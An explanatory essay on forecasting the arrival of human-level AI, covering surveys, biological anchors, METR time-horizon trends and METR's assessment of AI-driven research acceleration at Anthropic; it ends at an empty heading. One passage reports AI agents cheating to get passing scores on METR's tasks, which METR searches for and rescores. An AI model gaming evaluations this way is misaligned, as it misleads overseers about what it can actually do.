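Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor predictions before they looked at any. They drew on the psychologist James Shanteau's research into which tasks let experts develop good judgement. Weather forecasters do well because they make the same kind of prediction every day and find out the next day whether they were right. They can also break the problem into parts, such as temperature and pressure, and measure each one. The first human-level AI, by contrast, will happen only once, and a researcher who predicts it may wait decades for the result. No one can confidently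 list the abilities that are still missing or say how long each will take.

Building AI is also a different skill from forecasting it. A researcher can publish excellent papers on one type of algorithm without thinking much about how fast the whole field is moving. In 2022, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023 they moved the date to 2025, although 80,000 Hours judges that AI could arguably already do it in 2023.

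People with proven forecasting skill have not agreed on a date either. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus' definition. A year later, using the same definition, Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. Timing may explain some of the difference, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety moved its own dates earlier. The team's interest in AI may also have given it better information, or attracted members who already expected AI to advance quickly.

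### How recent forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts of HLMI for 2042, but many shorter forecasts have come due. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares 18 months of them with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In his assessment, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd includes his own forecasts, some of which he made as a member of FRI's panel:

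| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's tests | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
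| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The researchers' largest known error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. An OpenAI model appears to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd's forecast was little better. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights.

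Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% would be to 20%, but he had been expecting something closer to 12%.

The first reason weakens the record as evidence that forecasters are too cautious. If the new pace lasts, everyone who expected a slower one will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so five low forecasts would not be five independent errors. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he was not a neutral judge, since he had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. FRI has nevertheless reached a similar conclusion about its own panel in *What Experts and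 Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), which says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Whether to believe company leaders

Leaders of AI companies gave some of the earliest dates. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was confident of very powerful AI within two to three years and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expected AGI in three to five, as Hastings-Woodhouse reports in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. These forecasts may be biased, because a belief that AGI is near helps leaders raise money and hire staff, and people who doubt it are unlikely to end up running such a company. But leaders also see new models months before the public does, so the possible bias isn't enough reason to ignore their forecasts.

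How accurate company leaders have been depends on how their predictions are scored. Todd finds that what leaders said would happen in six months generally happened in six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts any missed deadline as a failure, and by September 2026 it had marked four of five settled predictions as misses. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, and five is a tiny sample. The two assessments also conflict less than they seem to, because the site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would consider it fairly good.

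Todd's evidence suggests multiplying the timelines in leaders' short forecasts by one to three. Applying the same factor to Amodei's forecast of two to three years would put the arrival of powerful AI two to nine years after he spoke, or roughly 2027 to 2034. But the factor may not hold for a forecast of several years, because it comes from predictions about the next six months, when leaders can already see the products in development. Superforecasters made larger errors than leaders, even though they had no AI company to promote.

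### From benchmarks to the date of AGI

Forecasters can underestimate benchmark scores without predicting AGI too late. Their dates for AGI would be too late if they had been right about how AGI depends on benchmark scores and wrong only about how quickly the scores would rise, but they may have been wrong about both. When AI reaches a score far ahead of schedule and still can't do the job that the benchmark was supposed to represent, the result is partly evidence that progress is fast and partly evidence that the benchmark was a poor guide.

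Todd's results suggest that the size of the error depends heavily on what people were predicting. In August 2025 he expected AI to need until 2030 to reach 97% on FrontierMath, but it reached 94% in 13 months, about four times as fast. Speeding up AI Impacts' forecast by the same factor would shorten the wait from 18 years to four and a half and move the date from 2042 to 2029. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, so their record gives no reason to expect those effects sooner than forecast. A forecast of HLMI covers both what AI can do, which forecasters have recently underestimated, and whether it can do every task more cheaply than people, which they have hardly any record of predicting. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so the field cannot use them to check how well calibrated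 its forecasters are.

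## Why extrapolating trends gives different dates

Forecasters who distrust expert opinion can measure something about AI, work out how fast it is growing, and calculate when it will reach the level they associate with human-level AI. If the growth is exponential, the calculation takes one line:

t = log(L / Q) / log(g)

Here t is the number of years until the threshold, Q is the quantity's value today, g is its yearly growth factor, and L is the level the forecaster sets as the threshold. A thousandfold increase takes three years if the quantity grows tenfold a year, and about five years if it grows fourfold.

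An error in any of the three inputs moves the date. If Q or L is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by one year at tenfold annual growth and by 1.7 years at fourfold, however far away the threshold is. An error in the growth rate, g, changes the whole wait proportionally, so it moves the date more when the threshold is further away. Q and g come from data, but L is usually a guess because nobody has built the system in question and measured it.

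### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used computing power as the measured quantity. In a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with the algorithms of the time. No such model existed, so she looked to biology, which had already produced human intelligence. She gave each of six estimates, or anchors, a weight according to how plausible she found it:

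| Anchor | Assumed cost of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | Training a roughly brain-sized network on tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
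| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems since neurons first evolved | 10% |

The other 10% was for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

Cotra's central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A person of 32 has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so their brain has done about 10^24 FLOP, which is the lifetime figure. The evolution figure is about 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 times larger. The neural-network anchors lie in between, and the compute required rises about a thousandfold with each step from short to medium to long tasks.

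Cotra then projected how much computation the best-funded project could afford in each future year, and how much less it would need as algorithms improved. Her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010.

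In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had lowered her threshold to AI that could automate AI research, and she thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. Both changes reduced L. Progress had also been faster than she expected. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for AGI from about 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024. He names further thought about Cotra's update as a possible reason in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

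Cotra's growth rates turned out to be too low. She assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade hardware has improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, doubling every 1.7 years, and algorithms by a factor of 3 a year, doubling in less than eight months. In five years, algorithms would become three to six times as efficient at Cotra's rate and more than 200 times as efficient at theirs, a difference of more than one and a half orders of magnitude.

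The anchors themselves are harder to judge. Companies have since trained single models, including GPT-4, with well over 10^24 FLOP without causing anything like a second industrial revolution. The bare lifetime figure was therefore too low, though Cotra had given it little weight. No training run has come close to the evolution figure.

### From computing power to years

Effective compute combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, so effective compute would grow tenfold each year. The computation companies use in their largest training runs, not counting better algorithms, has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 1.7 years.

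The 17 orders of magnitude between Cotra's smallest and largest anchors would therefore take 17 years to cover at the faster rate and 28 at the slower one. Neither rate is certain. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms have recently been improving sixfold each year. With that estimate, total growth would rise to 22.5-fold a year, and each order of magnitude would take about nine months.

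Extrapolating these trends gives the year when a certain amount of effective compute will be available, provided that money, chips and power keep up, but not what AI will be able to do with it. Genewein and colleagues think abilities could grow in proportion to effective compute, and therefore exponentially, or that each equal step in ability could need ten times as much effective compute, in which case abilities would grow only linearly.

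### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizons come closer to measuring ability itself. Ordinary benchmarks rarely last long enough to show a trend, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. When models get nearly everything right, researchers write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR solved this by rating every task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

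METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. To set each task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

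METR finds the trend by plotting the horizons of leading models against their release dates. For models from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a fixed date. The pace of progress can therefore be summarised by the time the horizon takes to double.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

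### Extrapolating from 16 hours

By spring 2026 the best models had outgrown METR's tasks. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, the trend would reach longer tasks on these dates:

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 122 days | Doubling every 207 days |
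|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months (January 2027) | 14 months (May 2027) | 23 months (March 2028) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months (December 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) | 47 months (March 2030) |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 30 months (October 2028) | 41 months (September 2029) | 70 months (January 2032) |

The fastest rate is METR's estimate for models since 2024, from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The middle rate is the four-month doubling that people often quote for recent models, and the slowest is roughly the seven-month doubling that METR originally found for models since 2019. The answers range from ten months to almost six years, even though everyone using the table would accept the same measurements.

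METR's data cannot show which row corresponds to AGI. A work-month might be enough for a substantial software project, while ten work-years is more like a small research programme. METR also counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it up. An example is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them.

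Requiring AI to be more reliable makes the dates later. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours, 2.4 doublings short of 16 hours. Starting from three hours instead of 16 adds seven months to every date in the fastest column and sixteen months to every date in the slowest.

Even 80% is too low for many uses. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a discussion of the chart on Gary Marcus' newsletter, puts the requirement for autonomous commercial use at 95% to 99.9%. If METR's S-shaped curve passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at three hours, it reaches 95% at about half an hour and 99% at about four minutes. Starting from four minutes instead of 16 hours would take eight extra doublings, which adds two to four and a half years. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and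 a few faulty ones could distort the result.

### Which doubling time to believe

The estimated pace of progress depends on which years the forecaster includes. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Forecasters who think the faster pace will last will use the recent figure, while those who attribute it to luck or to the temporary effect of a new technique will give more weight to the long-run average.

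There was reason to expect the effect to be temporary, because much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly because they had started from so little. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, posted on the forum LessWrong after METR's January results, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation.

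Growth in the time horizon had not slowed by November 2026. On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, the pace that the LessWrong post had predicted would end.

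A time horizon that starts at 40 hours at Astra's release in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months reaches a work-month in April 2027, a work-year in May 2028 and ten work-years in May 2029. These dates are one to four months earlier than those in the middle column of the table. But METR changed its tasks between the two starting points, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if both had come from the same test.

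### How well METR knows the starting point

To find a model's limit, METR needs enough tasks that the model can't do. Its January suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member counts 19 software tasks of more than eight hours and says Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart. Extrapolating from the top instead of the bottom makes the predicted date for any given task length about 11 months earlier at the fastest doubling rate, and two years earlier at the slowest. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early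 2026 could have been a statistical artefact, though METR's November results make this less likely.

Compared with that, METR's known mistakes have been small. In March 2026 it corrected an error in its regularisation, a statistical adjustment that stops a curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, which moves a forecast by one to two months.

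Cheating is a worse problem. An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task properly. METR uses software to search for such runs, and several people then check them and change the scores where necessary. In June 2026, METR got three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it scored the cheating, and it did not consider the results robust. A forecaster could therefore get three different dates from the same model's attempts at the same tasks.

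The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

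Leading models crossed most of this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 reached about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes. A trend line that includes those years may exaggerate how quickly AI can cross the harder parts of the scale. Fithian found the relationship close to regular on the rest of the scale, so his result casts less doubt on the doublings since then.

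### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work, in that they come with clear instructions and a program can score the result. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the agents don't have to deal with anyone else, seldom have to economise on a limited resource and are rarely punished for a mistake. METR rated its original tasks for such "messiness", and Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks METR should have made this the headline result. He also objects that METR timed too few people and that they weren't representative.

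METR accepts much of this. It says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and have no automatic measure of success. The human completion times it uses are also closer to those of a new employee or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project well, so they probably overstate how long an experienced worker would need.

Using figures from inside AI companies, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. People who know a project well may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. That could explain much of the gap, but would still leave a factor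 of three or four.

If real work were harder than METR's tasks by some constant factor, Q would be too high but the growth rate would still be right. Naam acknowledges that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, and at the latest pace METR measured, AI would close it in two years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives this optimistic reading some support. It compared software with other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels, though the data for many of those fields were less reliable.

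Naam's more serious claim is that the growth rate is also lower. He finds that the length of real tasks at OpenAI that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the whole wait for superhuman AI will be longer, and the gap between real tasks and METR's trend will keep growing.

OpenAI's own figures are somewhat more encouraging. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at these lengths more than doubled in seven months, which at least matches METR's long-run trend. Naam could still be right, because getting better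 at tasks of several hours has little effect on an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

Whether an AI succeeds at a task depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research institute Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

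METR's November study also included tasks that depend on judgment. The models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer at once, as it can in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to use for a skill such as choosing a research direction, where the results may take months to appear and experts may disagree about them. A forecaster who extends METR's trend to all AI research assumes that progress will carry over to such skills.

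### What extrapolation has predicted well

Despite these faults, METR's trend has predicted METR's own measurements well. OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR was already reporting that the doubling time, seven months in the long run, might have fallen to four. If the horizon had doubled every four months over the 505 days until Astra's release, it would have reached about 32 hours, which is within half a doubling of the roughly 40 hours METR later measured. Doubling every seven months would have taken it to only 10 hours.

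The trend also proved more accurate than some faster forecasts. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps fast enough for an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that AI was improving somewhat faster than it had historically, but without the very large jumps those arguments had suggested.

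Such simple methods can beat detailed arguments because a trend with many separate causes is less likely to stop when one of them runs out. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements, and only a few to breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A forecaster can also expect researchers to find more improvements next year without knowing what they will be.

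The weakness of this argument is that growth can look exponential until shortly before it levels off. METR has seen no sign of slowing, so it can't estimate where a ceiling might be. The growth rate could also rise if AI speeds up AI research as much as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it might.

Forecasters who use the trend therefore rarely adopt its date unchanged. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published two models, one of which extended the trend in METR's time horizons. The models' median dates for a superhuman coder, an AI that could replace the best software engineers, were 2027 and 2028. Lifland, who worked on the models, put his own median at 2030, partly because he thought the models might be flawed or leave out something important.

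The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes a similar allowance in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and thinks METR's trend would take AI past human level near the early end of his range. But he gives only a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, and his median is 2034. He adds the extra years to allow for a shortage of computing power, for AI's difficulty learning on the job, and for the possibility that AI is unsuited to many jobs in ways that its other weaknesses have so far hidden.

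## How AI that speeds up AI research widens the range

Once AI does a large share of AI research, the pace of progress depends on how good AI has already become. Extending a trend line then becomes unreliable, because it assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate. In Good's intelligence explosion, each improvement brings the next one sooner. But the feedback could be too weak to speed up research much, and the date of superhuman AI may differ by years between the two cases.

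### The loop, step by step

People in the field call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. It has four steps:

1. Researchers at an AI company use their best model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data.
2. The company gets more research done each month than its staff could do alone.
3. The extra research produces better algorithms and data, so the next model is stronger, arrives sooner, or both.
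4. The stronger model takes over more of the work, and the loop starts again.

Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves people less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor.

Some of the gain is lost along the way. METR (2026) tried to estimate the second step at Anthropic in July, when the company was producing eight times as much code. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so METR used the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use to calculate how total output depends on several inputs. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. The other standard formulas METR tried also gave more than a doubling. All these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and that AI doesn't help with the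 rest of the job.

A company whose researchers are 2.8 times as productive won't necessarily progress 2.8 times as fast. Experiments still have to wait for chips, people duplicate each other's work, and the easiest improvements run out first.

### When the loop accelerates

A short equation describes these opposing effects:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

A is AI capability, for which algorithmic efficiency can serve as a proxy, and R is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress gets with more effort. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder further progress becomes as AI improves.

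If AI does all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A, the right-hand side becomes A^(λ − β). When λ/β is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate. When it is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. When it is below 1, the extra help from AI can't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and growth fades unless companies keep adding chips and people.

With a ratio above 1, growth is hyperbolic and would in theory reach infinity at a fixed date. Genewein and colleagues point out that no finite system does this. Frictions usually slow such growth long before that date and bend the curve into an S. The researchers think it is unknown at what point this would happen to AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

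Past progress gives a rough idea of the ratio. When A grows steadily, the benefit of rising effort must exactly cancel the growing difficulty. That happens only if λ/β equals the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, and cite another estimate of sixfold. They don't say how fast research effort has grown, but it might have kept pace with investment in hardware (2.5-fold a year) or with the computation in the largest training runs (fourfold). These figures give four possible ratios:

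| | Effort grows 2.5-fold a year | Effort grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Three of the four values are above 1, but they combine the same few rough numbers, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence for an explosion. They also describe years in which companies added both people and chips. Automated researchers would add labour without adding chips, and λ could be much lower for labour alone. This is the crux of Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement about how far AI can progress on fixed hardware.

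### Ten doublings at three different rates

Suppose that AI has to double some measure of ability ten times to reach the threshold, and that the first doubling takes 120 days. Small differences between later doublings add up:

| | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% longer than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three doublings | 325 days | 360 days | 397 days |
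| All ten doublings | about 780 days | 1,200 days | about 1,910 days |

The threshold is just over two years away in the accelerating case and more than five in the slowing case. Neither case requires an extreme value of λ/β. If β is 0.5, the ratio is about 1.3 in the accelerating case and about 0.7 in the slowing case, a narrower spread than that of the four rough ratios in the previous table, which run from 0.8 to 2.0. The accelerating case is also hyperbolic. If nothing slowed it, infinitely many doublings would fit into 1,200 days, the time ten doublings take at a constant pace.

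Forecasters can't distinguish these cases from early measurements. After 360 days, AI would have completed three doublings at a constant pace, about 3.4 in the accelerating case and about 2.7 in the slowing one. Both cases differ from the constant pace by less than half a doubling, while METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned 3.7 doublings. Companies also release only a few leading models a year, so a forecaster would have to fit the curve to a handful of uncertain points.

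Even a clear acceleration in AI progress could have a cause other than AI speeding up research. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster in 2024, apparently because companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this can raise the growth rate just once, whereas a strong feedback loop should keep raising it.

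In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd considered several explanations for a burst of progress that spring. One was a one-off increase in model size. Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger, so Anthropic might have brought future gains forward at a rate it couldn't sustain. Another was that AI had learned general skills for working as an agent, in which case progress on tests of those skills would continue to accelerate. A third was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company was progressing three times as fast. Todd thought the third explanation was probably wrong and the first was among the most plausible, but he couldn't rule any of them out.

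### What METR found at Anthropic

Evidence from inside a company can help separate these explanations. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of its 11 weeks at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's AI for free, mostly to analyse data.

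In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks, and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys, read documents about research that AI had done autonomously, and interviewed about 15 employees. The interviews followed a broad agenda, agreed in advance, that left out the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or internal systems.

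For its main measurement, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on AECI before and after October 2025. AECI is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. From this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

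The benchmark result depends heavily on how the analyst calculates it:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |

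The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when other developers are included: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The last row comes from Anthropic's technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic trained three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. The argument therefore depends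 most on models that outsiders can't test.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR rules out training compute as the cause of the acceleration because it is confident that the company's compute didn't start growing faster. Rodriguez reports that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration, but it considers this figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

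Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI by itself makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. But in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one employee's speed isn't the company's. If researchers were 12 times as productive and progress only 1.7 times as fast, λ would be about 0.2. If they were 2.8 times as productive, which was METR's July figure, λ would be about 0.5. Neither calculation is reliable, partly because research effort also includes computing power. Even if the staff's figure were accurate, it would be compatible with a modest acceleration and a weak loop.

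METR gives reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate AI's overall improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the pace may rise further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw signs that AI will soon contribute more on its own.

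METR found no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would be an important bottleneck over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. This uncertainty matters more for the date than the 80% figure does, since a bottleneck could hold the pace at about twice the old rate, or reduce it.

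Suppose that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is ten years away at the old pace. Doubling the pace cuts the wait to five years. METR's plausible range runs from 1.3 times the old pace, which makes the wait almost eight years, to 3 times, which makes it just over three. If the pace is twice the old one today and doubles again every year, the wait is about 26 months. METR's measurement alone isn't enough to determine which of these will happen, because it measures how fast Anthropic is moving now and gives little information about how that speed will change.

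### How far outsiders can check the assessment

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

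Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones. Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while its access depends on the company's cooperation. METR did contradict Anthropic on one point. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

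The result also surprised the people who produced it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In an earlier study that METR worked on with the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029 (METR, 2025). Effective compute is a different measure from AECI, but few of these people seem to have been trying to confirm an acceleration they already believed in.

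### How one forecast moved both ways

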